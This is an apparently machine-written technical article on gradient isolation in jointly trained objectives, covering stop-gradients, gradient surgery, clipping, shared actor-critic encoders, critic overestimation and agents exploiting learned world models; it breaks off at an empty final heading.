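# Gradient Isolation Between Jointly Trained Objectives

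## What a stop-gradient does and what it leaves connected

Gradient isolation is a technique for training a neural network, or several connected networks, on more than one objective at once. For example, a robot controller may learn to produce both text and arm movements, and a game-playing agent may learn both to choose moves and to predict its score. Because the objectives share parts of the network, training on one can damage what the network learned from another. It can also raise one score by changing the parts that produce another. Gradient isolation lets one part of the network use what another part computes, while preventing the first part's training signal from changing the second. The usual tool is the stop-gradient, a one-line operation. It completely blocks this route of influence, but the objectives can still affect each other through the values that parts pass to each other,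 the data, the choice of which models to keep and, in a lot of ordinary training code, a safety limit on the size of each step.

### Losses, gradients and shared parameters

A neural network is a set of nested functions with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. To train it, an engineer picks a loss, which measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the aim is usually to increase a reward instead. Losses and rewards are both called objectives.

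*A Gentle Introduction to torch.autograd* (2017), a tutorial for the PyTorch programming library, divides training into two passes. In the forward pass, the network runs its input through each function in turn to produce a guess. In the backward pass, or backpropagation, the software works back from the loss to the parameters, using the chain rule to find how fast the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly. Those rates of change are the gradient. An optimizer then moves each parameter a small step against its gradient, and the process repeats with new examples.

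Networks with several objectives usually share an encoder, or backbone, which turns the raw input into features, the intermediate numbers that later parts use. A head is a smaller part that takes the features as input and produces one kind of output. An image network, for example, might have one head that names an object and another that estimates its distance. In reinforcement learning, the common pairing is an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow.

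Often only one objective matters in itself, and the engineer adds an auxiliary loss because it seems likely to teach the encoder something useful. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a loss can help early in training and hurt later. Its example has a single parameter θ, a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ rises, so the auxiliary loss helps reduce the main loss faster. At θ = 5, the main loss pulls θ up towards 10 while the auxiliary loss pulls it down towards 0.

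That second situation is interference, in which one objective harms another as a side effect of lowering its own loss. In cross-objective gaming, one objective's score improves because training has changed or exploited another part's output, while the system does the intended task no better. Suppose an actor's objective is to raise the critic's estimate, and the estimate is c × a, where a is the action and c belongs to the critic, both starting at 1. If the actor's gradient can reach c, a step of 0.1 raises c to 1.1, and the actor's score improves for the same action. Blocking the gradient at c prevents this, but the actor can still drift towards actions for which the critic's estimate is wrong. Gaming is harder for an engineer to notice than interference because it improves a score instead of worsening one.

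### The operation itself

A stop-gradient, written sg, passes a value forward unchanged, so sg(x) = x, but has a derivative of zero in the backward pass, so d sg(x)/dx = 0. The documentation of JAX, a numerical library, gives the example of squaring x at x = 3. The result is 9 and the gradient is 6. With a stop-gradient around x, the result is still 9 but the gradient is 0, because the software treats x as a constant. PyTorch users call the same operation "detach". According to PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach*, the detached value shares memory with the original, so overwriting one overwrites the other.

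Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, give the full derivation for a large model. Their robot policy joins a pretrained vision-language backbone to a smaller action module, which reads the backbone's internal values through stop-gradient copies at every layer. Every path from the continuous-action loss to the backbone passes through a stop-gradient, so the gradient of that loss with respect to every backbone parameter is exactly zero. The forward computation gives the same numbers whether the stop-gradients are on or off. The losses on text and on a tokenized version of the actions, which the model computes inside the backbone, still train it at full strength. Because the stop-gradients block a particular loss along a particular path, calling the backbone "insulated" is imprecise without saying from which loss.

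It is also easy to leave a path unblocked. In *Learning without Global Backpropagation via Synergistic Information Distillation* (2025), the network is a row of modules, each with its own loss. Each module receives its predecessor's output through a stop-gradient, so its loss can't train the predecessor. But every module also receives features from a shared extractor without a stop-gradient, so all the local losses train that extractor.

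Engineers also put stop-gradients on learning targets, so that training cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. A related technique, gradient routing, directs chosen gradients to chosen parameters.

### One training step, coupled and isolated

In this example, a network has one shared weight, w = 1, and one input, x = 1. The feature is z = wx, so z = 1. The main output is z, with a target of 1. An auxiliary head with its own weight, b = 1, outputs bz, with a target of 3. Both losses are half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1.

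At the start, the main loss and its gradient are both 0, so the main loss alone would change no weights. The auxiliary loss is ½(1 − 3)² = 2. Its gradient with respect to b is (bz − 3)z = −2, and its gradient with respect to w is (bz − 3)bx = −2. In coupled training, both weights therefore rise by 0.2. The change in w raises the main output to 1.2 and the main loss to ½(0.2)² = 0.02. Under isolation, the auxiliary head computes b × sg(z), so the gradient with respect to w is zero and only b changes.

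| | w | b | Main loss | Auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| After a coupled step | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.22 |
| After an isolated step | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.62 |

The last column shows that the head learns more slowly when it cannot change the feature it reads. In this example the head still reaches its target eventually, because b can rise to 3 by itself. In a real network, the features may lack information that the head needs, and training the head alone cannot supply it.

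Sometimes the purpose of a stop-gradient is to keep information out of the features. *Aligned, yet distinct* (2026) describes a method for separating what two kinds of data, such as images and text, have in common from what only one of them contains. In a test on synthetic images, the paired text left out shape, so the features for the common content should not carry it. A simple classifier could recover shape from those features with 32.4% accuracy when a stop-gradient blocked the reconstruction loss's gradient to them, and with 80.8% accuracy without it. Both versions preserved texture equally well. Without the stop-gradient, the reconstruction loss pushed whatever lowered its own error into the shared features, the same kind of interference the auxiliary loss causes above.

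### Freezing, separate networks and gradient surgery

Freezing is the operation people most often confuse with a stop-gradient. A frozen parameter does not change under any objective, while an isolated one still learns from its own. If the main target in the example became 2, an isolated w would move towards 2 and a frozen w would stay at 1. Freezing a module also doesn't stop gradients from passing through it. In PyTorch, the result of an operation takes part in the gradient computation if at least one of its inputs does, so a frozen module still passes gradients back to whatever produces its input. An actor can therefore learn from the gradient of a frozen critic, whereas a stop-gradient on the actor's output would block that gradient.

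Separate networks isolate the objectives more fully than either, because with no shared parameters, neither objective's gradient can change the other's network. *ACE-Brain-0* (2026) uses this approach for robots with different bodies. It measures interference by the inner product of two objectives' gradients, which is negative when a step that helps one would hurt the other. To keep these cross terms from arising, it trains a separate expert for each kind of body, then merges the experts. During the separate phase, the designer gives up any benefit that training on one objective could have had for another.

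Gradient surgery keeps the sharing and edits the gradients instead. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call two gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, that is, when they point more than 90 degrees apart. Their method, PCGrad, checks each pair. If gradients gᵢ and gⱼ conflict, it replaces gᵢ with

gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

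which removes the part of gᵢ that points against gⱼ, and it does the same to gⱼ in return. Gradients that do not conflict pass through untouched. With gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1), for instance, the plain sum is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the objective behind (1, 0). PCGrad turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and their sum, (0.5, 1.5), helps both. In the survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, this kind of method falls under gradient balancing, next to loss balancing, which only changes how much each loss counts.

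Gradient surgery would not have protected w. At the first step, the main loss is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero. Surgery detects no conflict, and the auxiliary gradient moves w to 1.2 as before. At the second step, the two gradients on w have opposite signs. Because w is a single number, they are directly opposed, so the projection deletes both and w stays at 1.2. The convergence proof by Yu and colleagues makes an exception for directly opposed gradients, which they think are unlikely with noisy batches of data and many parameters.

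One-sided rules suit the case where only one objective matters. Du and colleagues drop the auxiliary gradient on the shared weights whenever its cosine with the main gradient is negative. In the toy network, w makes the same initial slip to 1.2 under this rule, but the main loss then pulls it back towards 1. When they tried the rule on image classification with an unhelpful auxiliary task, it eventually recovered the accuracy of training on the main task alone. However, it began blocking the auxiliary gradient only at around step 15,000, probably in part because estimates of the cosine from small batches are noisy. *CORD* (2026) uses a one-sided projection for language-model agents that learn from rewards and from imitating another model at the same time. Its main experiments leave the reward gradient unchanged and project the imitation gradient when the two conflict.

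All these methods assume that the harm comes from conflict between gradients. Yu and colleagues hold that conflict is harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, tested the assumption on 63 training runs of a small transformer that learned both to draw coloured grids and to answer questions about them. No measure of the direction of conflict early in training reliably predicted the final balance between the two tasks, and suppressing conflict more and more strongly did not improve that balance. A PCGrad-style method averaged 0.820 on the joint score, against 0.814 for simply adding the gradients. The models were tiny, and most methods almost perfected the drawing task, so the result may not carry over to large models. Still,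 it suggests that low measured conflict is poor evidence that two objectives are not interfering with each other.

A stop-gradient avoids the question, since it does not try to judge which gradients are harmful. It blocks the helpful ones as well.

### Influence without a gradient

Now suppose the main output uses the head. It becomes z + 0.5bz, with a target of 1.5, and stop-gradients on both sides block each loss's gradient from reaching the other's weight. The output starts at 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the main loss is 0. The head takes the same isolated step as before, which moves b to 1.2 and the main output to 1.6. The main loss is now ½(0.1)² = 0.005, although no gradient has crossed between the two sides. The head affected the main loss through the forward path, in which one part computes a value that another part uses.

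The main loss now has a gradient of 0.1 on w, and its next step lowers w to 0.99. Training the head keeps moving bz towards its target of 3. Half of 3 is 1.5, which already equals the main target, so the main loss can keep falling only if w shrinks towards zero, and b has to grow ever larger to compensate. The auxiliary objective therefore still changes the shared weight, through the main objective's gradient. A larger network might learn to discount the head's output before w shrank that far, but the stop-gradient would not be the reason.

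Through the data path, the head can affect the main output without any connection inside the network. Let the main output be wx again, and suppose the true rule is y = x². At x = 1, the weight w = 1 is correct. Now suppose the head's output determines which examples come next, much as an actor's actions determine the data its critic trains on, and this shifts the data from x = 1 to x = 2. The correct answer there is 4, but the network outputs 2. One step takes w to 1.4, and repeated steps take it to 2, where the error at x = 2 vanishes. The loss at x = 1 has then risen from 0 to ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5. A stop-gradient blocks none of these updates, because they all come from the main loss.

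This path also limits what anyone can prove about isolation. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (Hao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of agents that start from identical actors and differ only in whether the critic's gradient can reach the features it shares with the actor. Its theorem specifies exactly what blocking the gradient removes, but only for the first update on the same batch of data. After that, the actors behave differently, so they collect and learn from different experience.

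The selection path lies outside gradient training. An engineer or automated search that keeps the settings, checkpoints or models with the best scores can favour those in which one part happens to inflate another's score, regardless of the gradients between the parts.

### Clipping gradients by their joint size

Gradient clipping is another link that a stop-gradient can leave in place. Very large gradients can ruin a training run, so engineers limit their length. If the gradient g has length ‖g‖ and the limit is c, clipping leaves g alone when ‖g‖ ≤ c and otherwise multiplies it by c/‖g‖. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the practice as almost standard for large language models and notes that it leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. The standard function, PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_*, computes the length over all the parameters it receives, as if their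 gradients formed a single vector. If an engineer passes it the whole network's parameters, a large gradient in one part shrinks the step in every other part.

Suppose the clipping limit is 1, the main gradient has length 0.6, and an isolated head's gradient has length 8. The main gradient alone would not be clipped. Together the two have a length of √(0.6² + 8²), about 8.02, so clipping divides both by 8.02 and the main gradient falls to about 0.075. The main objective's updates keep their direction but are an eighth as large, and their size now depends on the head's gradient.

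Hao and colleagues measured this in their isolated agents by multiplying all rewards by a constant, which preserves the game's incentives but makes the critic's errors larger. As the constant rose from 0.25 to 4, the gradient from the critic's loss to the shared features stayed at zero, and the actor's own gradient on those features hardly changed, going from 0.158 to 0.151. The gradient inside the critic's head grew from 2.7 to 98. The clipping multiplier, which also scaled the actor's gradient, fell from 0.36 to 0.01. The effect of that shrinkage on the weights depends on the optimizer. These agents used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so it would largely cancel out a steady reduction but not one that varies sharply from batch to batch.

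Choghari and colleagues also clip all gradients in their robot policy to a joint length of 1.0, and they weight the continuous-action loss ten times as heavily as the token losses. A burst of error in the action module could therefore slow the backbone's learning for a step, even with every gradient between them blocked. A simple fix is to clip each part's gradients separately. Hao and colleagues avoided this interaction in one of their two main experiments by using plain gradient descent without clipping, so that experiment gives the cleaner comparison of what the stop-gradient does.

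## Actors that share an encoder with their critic

In the toy example, the actor raised its score by changing the critic's weight c. A similar problem can occur in ordinary robot-control code. In DDPG, TD3 and SAC, three common methods for learning continuous movements, the critic's estimate, Q, depends on both the situation and the action. The actor's loss is −Q (SAC adds a bonus for varied actions). If the actor and critic are separate networks, training can lower the actor's loss only by changing its actions. If they share an encoder, training can also lower that loss by changing the critic's input features.

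Engineers share the encoder mainly to save computation. In the image-based agents of *Improving Sample Efficiency in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning from Images* (Yarats, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the encoder holds over 90% of the parameters. Without sharing, agents with memory duplicate even more. The standard agent in *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (Yang and Nguyen, 2021) has five recurrent modules, which carry information from one time step to the next: one in the actor, one in each of two critics, and one in each of the two slowly updated copies of the critics that supply learning targets. The computation in all five grows with the length of the history.

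### How sharing adds two gradient terms

*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) derives what goes wrong when an actor and critic share an encoder. The agents need memory, so their input is a history h of past observations and actions. An encoder with parameters φ turns h into features z. The actor's head π, with parameters ν, turns z into an action, and the critic's head Q, with parameters ω, turns z and an action into a value estimate.

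Start with separate encoders. Let z₁ be the actor's features, from an encoder with parameters φ₁, and z₂ the critic's, from one with parameters φ₂. The critic's loss is

½ (Q(z₂, a) − y)²

where a is an action from stored experience. The target y is the reward that followed plus a discounted estimate for the next step, and the software treats y as a constant. The actor's loss is

−Q(z₂, π(z₁))

All four sets of parameters appear in this second formula, but by convention it trains only φ₁ and ν, the actor's own. By the chain rule, its gradient on the actor's encoder is

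−(∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂z₁)(∂z₁/∂φ₁)

The actor's gradient reaches its encoder through the action. It is the product of the derivative of the critic's estimate with respect to the action (∂Q/∂a), the derivative of the action with respect to the features, and the derivative of the features with respect to the encoder's parameters. If no small change in the action would raise the estimate, ∂Q/∂a is zero and the actor's loss doesn't update the encoder.

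Now let one encoder φ serve both, add the two losses together, and differentiate the sum with respect to everything. The actor's part of the gradient on φ becomes

−(∂Q/∂a)(∂π/∂z)(∂z/∂φ) − (∂Q/∂z)(∂z/∂φ)

and the critic's head, which previously received nothing from the actor's loss, receives −∂Q/∂ω. These are the extra terms. The one on φ moves the features towards values for which the critic's estimate is higher, with the action unchanged. The one on ω makes the critic's head give a higher estimate for the same features and the same action. Neither contains ∂Q/∂a, so neither depends on whether a better action exists. They are cross-objective gaming built into the arithmetic, and they need no clever agent to discover them.

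How much of this happens in a given program depends on which parameters each optimizer updates, and with which loss. Many implementations use two optimizers, one for the actor's parameters and one for the critic's. The actor's optimizer then never updates ω, but if it also updates the shared encoder, the extra term on φ remains. Separate encoders protect the critic only if the actor's loss doesn't update the critic's parameters. If a single optimizer trains both networks on the sum of their losses, both terms return, because −Q also depends on φ₂ and ω.

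### One step in numbers

Suppose the critic is Q = ωz − (a − 1)², where the shared encoder outputs z = φ and the actor outputs a = νz. The best action is 1, and the term ωz does not depend on the action. With initial values ω = 2, φ = 1 and ν = 0.5, the action is 0.5 and Q = 2 − 0.25 = 1.75.

The extra terms raise φ at a rate of ω = 2 and ω at a rate of z = 1. A step of 0.1 along those terms alone gives φ = 1.2 and ω = 2.1. With the action held at 0.5, the estimate Q rises by 0.52, to 2.1 × 1.2 − 0.25 = 2.27, although the agent acts no better than before. A step on ν alone does improve the action, moving it to 0.6, but raises Q by only 0.09, to 2 − 0.16 = 1.84.

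Separate encoders are one remedy. Two cheaper ones keep a single encoder and change the actor's loss. Ni and colleagues hold the critic constant inside it:

−Q(sg(z), π(z)), with ω also constant

The gradient still passes through the critic to the action, as it does through any frozen module, and from there into the encoder. Only the extra terms disappear. The older remedy also detaches the actor's input features, which gives −Q(sg(z), π(sg(z))). The actor's loss then trains only ν, and the encoder learns from the critic's loss.

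The next table shows the result of one full step on the actor's loss under each arrangement, leaving out the critic's own loss. The last column is the estimate that the critic from before the step would give for the new action.

| Arrangement | φ read by the critic | ω | Action | Estimate | Original critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Shared encoder, all terms | 1.25 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.56 | 1.94 |
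| Separate encoders | 1 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
| Shared, critic constant | 1.05 | 2 | 0.63 | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| Shared, actor blocked from encoder | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.84 |

With all terms active, the estimate ends about 0.62 higher than the original critic would give. The action also improves the most, but only because the best action here happens to be larger than the current one. The action is νz, so inflating z enlarges it. If the best action were 0, the extra term on φ would push the action away from it.

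The constant critic leaves a smaller discrepancy of 0.10. The actor's loss changes φ to improve the action, but the critic's estimate also depends on φ, so it moves as a side effect. This interference through the forward path can move the estimate in either direction. If the best action were 0, the same step would have lowered the critic's ωz by 0.10. Blocking the actor's gradient from the encoder removes this interference as well, but the action improves slightly less.

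In real training, the critic's loss pulls inflated estimates back towards the target. But the target includes the critic's estimate for the next step, usually from a slowly updated copy. Once that copy takes on the inflated estimates, the target is inflated too, and a discount factor of 0.99 carries nearly all of the next step's inflation into the estimate for the step before.

### Blocking the actor from an image encoder

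Yarats and colleagues ran the experiment that made the full block popular. They combined SAC with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a few features by reconstructing the image from them. They tested the agents on six simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds per task.

In the first setup, only the reconstruction loss trained the encoder. The actor and critic learned from the encoder's features, but their gradients did not reach it. Updating the encoder more often helped, but the agent still did worse than one that received the true positions and velocities instead of images. The features were good for reconstructing the image, but the encoder had received no gradient that reflected what the task needed. In the second setup, the actor, the critic and the reconstruction loss all trained the encoder. Training became unstable, and the agent did worse than in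 the first setup.

They traced the trouble to the random noise that their type of autoencoder adds to its features and to the actor's gradient. Blocking that gradient from the shared encoder improved results considerably. They explained that changing the encoder through the actor's loss also changes the Q-function inside that loss, which anticipates the later derivation. The ablation shows that the actor's gradient did harm in these agents, but it cannot confirm the derivation in detail because it removes the entire gradient from the encoder, both the extra term and the legitimate one that runs through the action.

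The final agent, SAC+AE, trains its shared convolutional layers, which process the image, on the critic's loss and the reconstruction loss. The actor and critic each have their own fully connected layer after these, so the actor can still adapt the features somewhat. Yarats and colleagues argue that the actor loses little by not training the convolutional layers. SAC's ideal policy is a direct function of Q, with higher-valued actions more probable, so features that suffice to compute Q should contain what the actor needs. Yang and Nguyen give a similar reason for training their shared memory module only on the critics' losses. A critic has to learn the value of every action in a situation, while an actor needs only the best one, so the critics' losses should produce a richer representation.

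That argument applies to an accurate critic, but the critic is not accurate early in training. Yarats and colleagues also found that the block slowed the learning signal to the encoder. They compensated by updating the convolutional layers in the critic's target copy faster than the rest of that copy.

*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced DrQ, an agent whose results support the claim that an encoder can learn good features for control from the critic's gradient alone. DrQ keeps the SAC+AE encoder and its rule that only the critic's optimizer may update the shared layers. It drops the reconstruction loss and instead reduces overfitting by randomly shifting each training image by up to four pixels. After 500,000 steps, DrQ's average score was higher than SAC+AE's on all six tasks, for instance 942 against 601 on a reaching task where the maximum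 is 1,000. Kostrikov and colleagues didn't test the effect of blocking the actor's gradient, so these scores don't show how much it contributed.

### Why shared memory encoders failed

Sharing an encoder does more measured harm in agents with memory, and the cause took longer to identify. Ni's earlier paper, *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs* (2021), compared a shared recurrent encoder with separate ones on two simple tasks, with all other settings the same. The shared version learned neither task. Its gradients were also larger, and the paper suggested that the critic's gradient might be overwhelming the actor's.

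Two years later, Ni and colleagues revisited that code and concluded that the instability came mainly from the extra terms in the actor's loss. *AMAGO* (2023), whose agent uses one Transformer for the actor, the critics and the target networks, reached the same diagnosis at about the same time. It found that the critic was receiving gradients from the actor's loss, and it removed those gradients while keeping the actor's gradient on the Transformer.

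In *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, Kachaev, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2025) saw a similar collapse and prevented it by blocking the critic's gradient rather than the actor's. They trained a TD3 agent on simulated robots, with three runs per setting. When both losses updated a shared Transformer, the gradients grew to extreme values and performance collapsed. When only the actor's loss updated it, the agent did about as well as one with separate Transformers. They attribute the collapse to a conflict between the actor's and critic's objectives. (The paper's list of variants swaps the two labels, but its figure captions and recommendation agree on which variant worked.)

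This appears to contradict SAC+AE, where the critic's gradient could safely train the encoder but the actor's gradient did harm. The derivation offers a way to reconcile the two results. The extra term on φ enters through the critic's input features, so a stop-gradient there blocks both the critic's loss and the extra term from reaching the encoder. Both remedies may therefore work because they block the extra term, and the results of Kachaev and colleagues do not settle whether the two legitimate gradients seriously conflicted.

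Agents with a constant critic provide better evidence on that point, because both losses still train the encoder. If conflict between the losses were the main problem, these agents should fail too, but AMAGO stayed stable in all of its more than 120 trials on a benchmark of memory tasks. This suggests that the extra terms are the main problem, although AMAGO also changed the Transformer's architecture and trained on several discount factors at once, which could also explain its stability. A version with the shared update but without those other changes collapsed in 9 of 39 environments, so removing the extra terms was probably necessary but not sufficient for stability.

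Reward scale also remains a concern, because multiplying all rewards by 10 makes the actor's loss about 10 times larger and the critic's squared loss about 100 times larger, which shifts the balance between them on the shared encoder. AMAGO handles this by continually rescaling the critic's outputs to a standard range. An agent that blocks one of the two losses from the encoder doesn't need to balance them there.

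In preliminary experiments, Ni and colleagues compared the constant critic with the full block and saw "negligible differences" in performance, but they give no figures. The experiments used PyBullet, a set of simulated robot tasks with some of the sensor readings hidden. By their own analysis, these tasks need only a short memory, in some cases two steps, so the comparison would not have shown whether the actor's gradient helps an encoder learn what to remember over hundreds of steps. They chose the constant critic for consistency with the derivation, not because it scored higher.

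It is certain from the algebra that summing the losses over a shared encoder introduces the two extra terms, and that following them raises Q without regard to the action. Experiments with several kinds of agent have shown that gradients from the actor or the critic can wreck a shared encoder. Good evidence suggests that the extra terms are usually the cause, but a cleaner test would train the same agent with and without them and change nothing else.

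Sharing an encoder also causes a problem that blocking the actor's gradient cannot fix. Many agents train two critics and use the lower of their estimates to limit overestimation. Yang and Nguyen found that critics sharing a memory module gave highly correlated estimates. When the two estimates are nearly equal, taking the lower one changes little, so it may no longer limit overestimation. The critics' errors become similar in the forward pass, because both critics start from the same features.

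### Encoders in agents from 2025 and 2026

Some agents that learn from images still use an encoder trained by the critic, though this does not always help. In *Squint*, Almuzairee and Christensen (2026) train a robot arm in simulation for 15 minutes and then run it in the real world, where it succeeded in 91.3% of trials. Their actor and critic share a two-layer image encoder that only the critic's loss updates, and each has its own layer after the encoder. They took this design from earlier agents, and in their ablations it brought negligible gains on their eight tasks. This may be because the encoder is tiny and most of the tasks took under six minutes to learn. *PAMD* (2026), which studies how to measure the similarity of two situations, also trains the encoder on the critic's loss and not the actor's, but adds a loss for the representation.

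Memory agents more often train the shared encoder with both the actor and critic losses. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) builds on a recent version of AMAGO, with an actor and four critic heads on one shared encoder, and both losses train that encoder over whole tasks.

*Echo* (2026) avoids the problem by giving the critic the simulator's exact state, while the actor receives images through its own encoder. The critic's gradient passes through the action into that encoder, which can therefore learn features useful for acting. Since the critic doesn't receive those features, changing them can affect the critic's estimate only by changing the action. This requires a simulator that exposes its state during training.

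*Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) isolates the encoder from both the actor and the critic. Its agent, MR.Q, trains the encoder to predict the next reward, the features of the next state and whether the episode will end, then trains the value function and the policy separately on the encoder's features. With one set of hyperparameters across 118 environments, MR.Q had the best average results on two of four benchmarks. Yarats and colleagues had found a fully isolated encoder inadequate, but theirs learned only to reconstruct images. MR.Q's encoder learns about the task by predicting rewards and the consequences of actions.

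In the original theory behind MR.Q, the policy could influence the encoder without sending it a gradient. The encoder predicts features of the next state and the next action together, and the policy chooses that action, so every change in the policy would move the encoder's target. MR.Q therefore predicts features of the next state alone. Restoring the old target lowered the average score by about 150 points out of 1,000 on control tasks with numerical inputs. The encoder still affects the value function and the policy, because each encoder update changes their inputs. MR.Q updates the encoder in periodic bursts to keep those inputs stable in between. The policy also still affects the encoder through the data it collects, and it can still settle on actions that the critic overrates.

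## Actors that exploit critics and simulators they cannot change

An actor can raise its score without changing the critic's parameters, by finding actions that the critic overrates. Training makes this likely because it reinforces actions the critic scores highly, even when those scores are wrong. The same problem arises when an actor trains inside a learned simulator, where it can find situations that the simulator predicts too favourably.

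### Picking the best-looking action

Suppose every action is worth 0, and the critic's error on each action is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate for a randomly picked action is right on average, but the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. With 10 actions, the highest error averages about 1.54, so the critic overestimates the chosen action by that much on average. With 100 actions, the average overestimate rises to about 2.51. Searching over more actions increases the overestimate even though the critic is no less accurate.

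A second critic with independent errors would rate the chosen action at 0 on average, because its errors played no part in the choice. A cautious designer might use the lower of the two estimates:

| Actions searched | First critic's estimate for its favourite | Lower of two independent estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | just below 0 |

Taking the lower estimate removes the overestimate, but it underestimates the action's value when there was little search. If the critics' errors were identical, the extreme case of the correlated critics in the previous section, the lower estimate after searching 10 actions would still be 1.54.

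### How TD3 limits overestimation

The actors in the previous section don't compare a list of actions. They take small gradient steps towards higher estimates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that the bias survives this change. Imagine two small updates of equal size to the same actor, one following the critic's gradient and the other following the gradient of the true value. The update that follows the critic gives the higher estimate, and the other gives the higher true value. If the critic does not underrate the truly better actor on average, then

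estimate for the trained actor ≥ estimate for the better actor ≥ true value of the better actor ≥ true value of the trained actor

so the critic overrates the actor that training actually produces, or at best gets it exactly right. Each step may add little, but the excess enters the critic's targets, and the actor then moves further towards the overrated actions.

Gradient isolation does not prevent any of this, since the actor's loss in DDPG already updates only the actor. Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG on two simulated walking tasks and found that the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the rewards the actor went on to collect. They also varied how quickly the critic's target copy followed the critic. With a fixed actor, the estimates settled at similar values at every speed, but when the actor learned from the critic at the same time, fast-moving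 targets made the estimates diverge. The critic's training rule was the same in both cases, so the divergence came from the interaction between the actor and the critic.

Their agent, TD3, trains two critics towards one shared target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁′(s′, a′), Q₂′(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state, and Q₁′ and Q₂′ slowly updated copies of the critics. The action a′ comes from a slowly updated copy of the actor, with a little noise added to reduce the effect of narrow, mistaken peaks in the critics' estimates. TD3 also updates the actor only once for every two critic updates, which gives the critics time to reduce their errors.

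The next table shows the average return over ten runs of a million steps each, with and without the rule of taking the lower estimate.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 without the lower-estimate rule |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

The rule made a large difference on three tasks and almost none on HalfCheetah. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that it can also make the estimates too low. They prefer underestimation to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimates, so training does not amplify the error in the same way. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) nevertheless treats TD3's underestimation as a problem that needs correction.

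### Playing Doom inside a learned simulator

A world model is a learned simulator that predicts what will happen after an action. An agent can practise easily inside it, but can also learn to exploit the model's errors. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early and clear demonstration of this. In its task, based on the video game Doom, the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for every time step survived, up to 2,100. An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

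In "World Models", Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and trained one network to compress each frame and another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. After training both networks, they trained a controller with 1,088 parameters inside the game simulated by the second network. They used an evolutionary method, which tries many settings of the parameters and favours those that score well, so no gradient passed between the controller and the simulator in either direction.

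In early experiments, the controller still found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the simulator is least reliable in situations unlike its training data, and a controller can learn to reach those situations. Their controller also received the simulator's hidden state as an input, much as if a player could read the game engine's memory. Training the controller and simulator separately does not close this forward path.

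The simulator produces a probability distribution over possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses among them. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
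| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than random play. Exploitation is only part of the explanation, because at a temperature of 0.10 the simulated monsters never fire, whatever the player does. The simulator cannot produce the less likely outcomes in which a fireball appears, so any controller would survive there without learning to dodge.

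Raising the temperature brings the fireballs back. It also makes exploits less reliable, because a trick that needs a precise sequence of predictions fails when the predictions vary. At 1.15, the simulator was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. At 1.30, the simulator was too hard for the controller to learn well. Choosing by simulated score alone would have led to a temperature of 0.10, so finding a good setting required tests in the real game.

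*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a better simulator could avoid the problem altogether. It calls a simulator exploitable if the simulator ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real performance. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large, unless the simulator ranks every policy correctly or gives them all the same value. Training will not necessarily find a reversal, though, and the real loss from preferring the wrong policy may be tiny. The paper also derives a planning horizon short enough to rule out any reversal at or above a size the designer chooses.

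### How Dreamer agents keep the simulator honest

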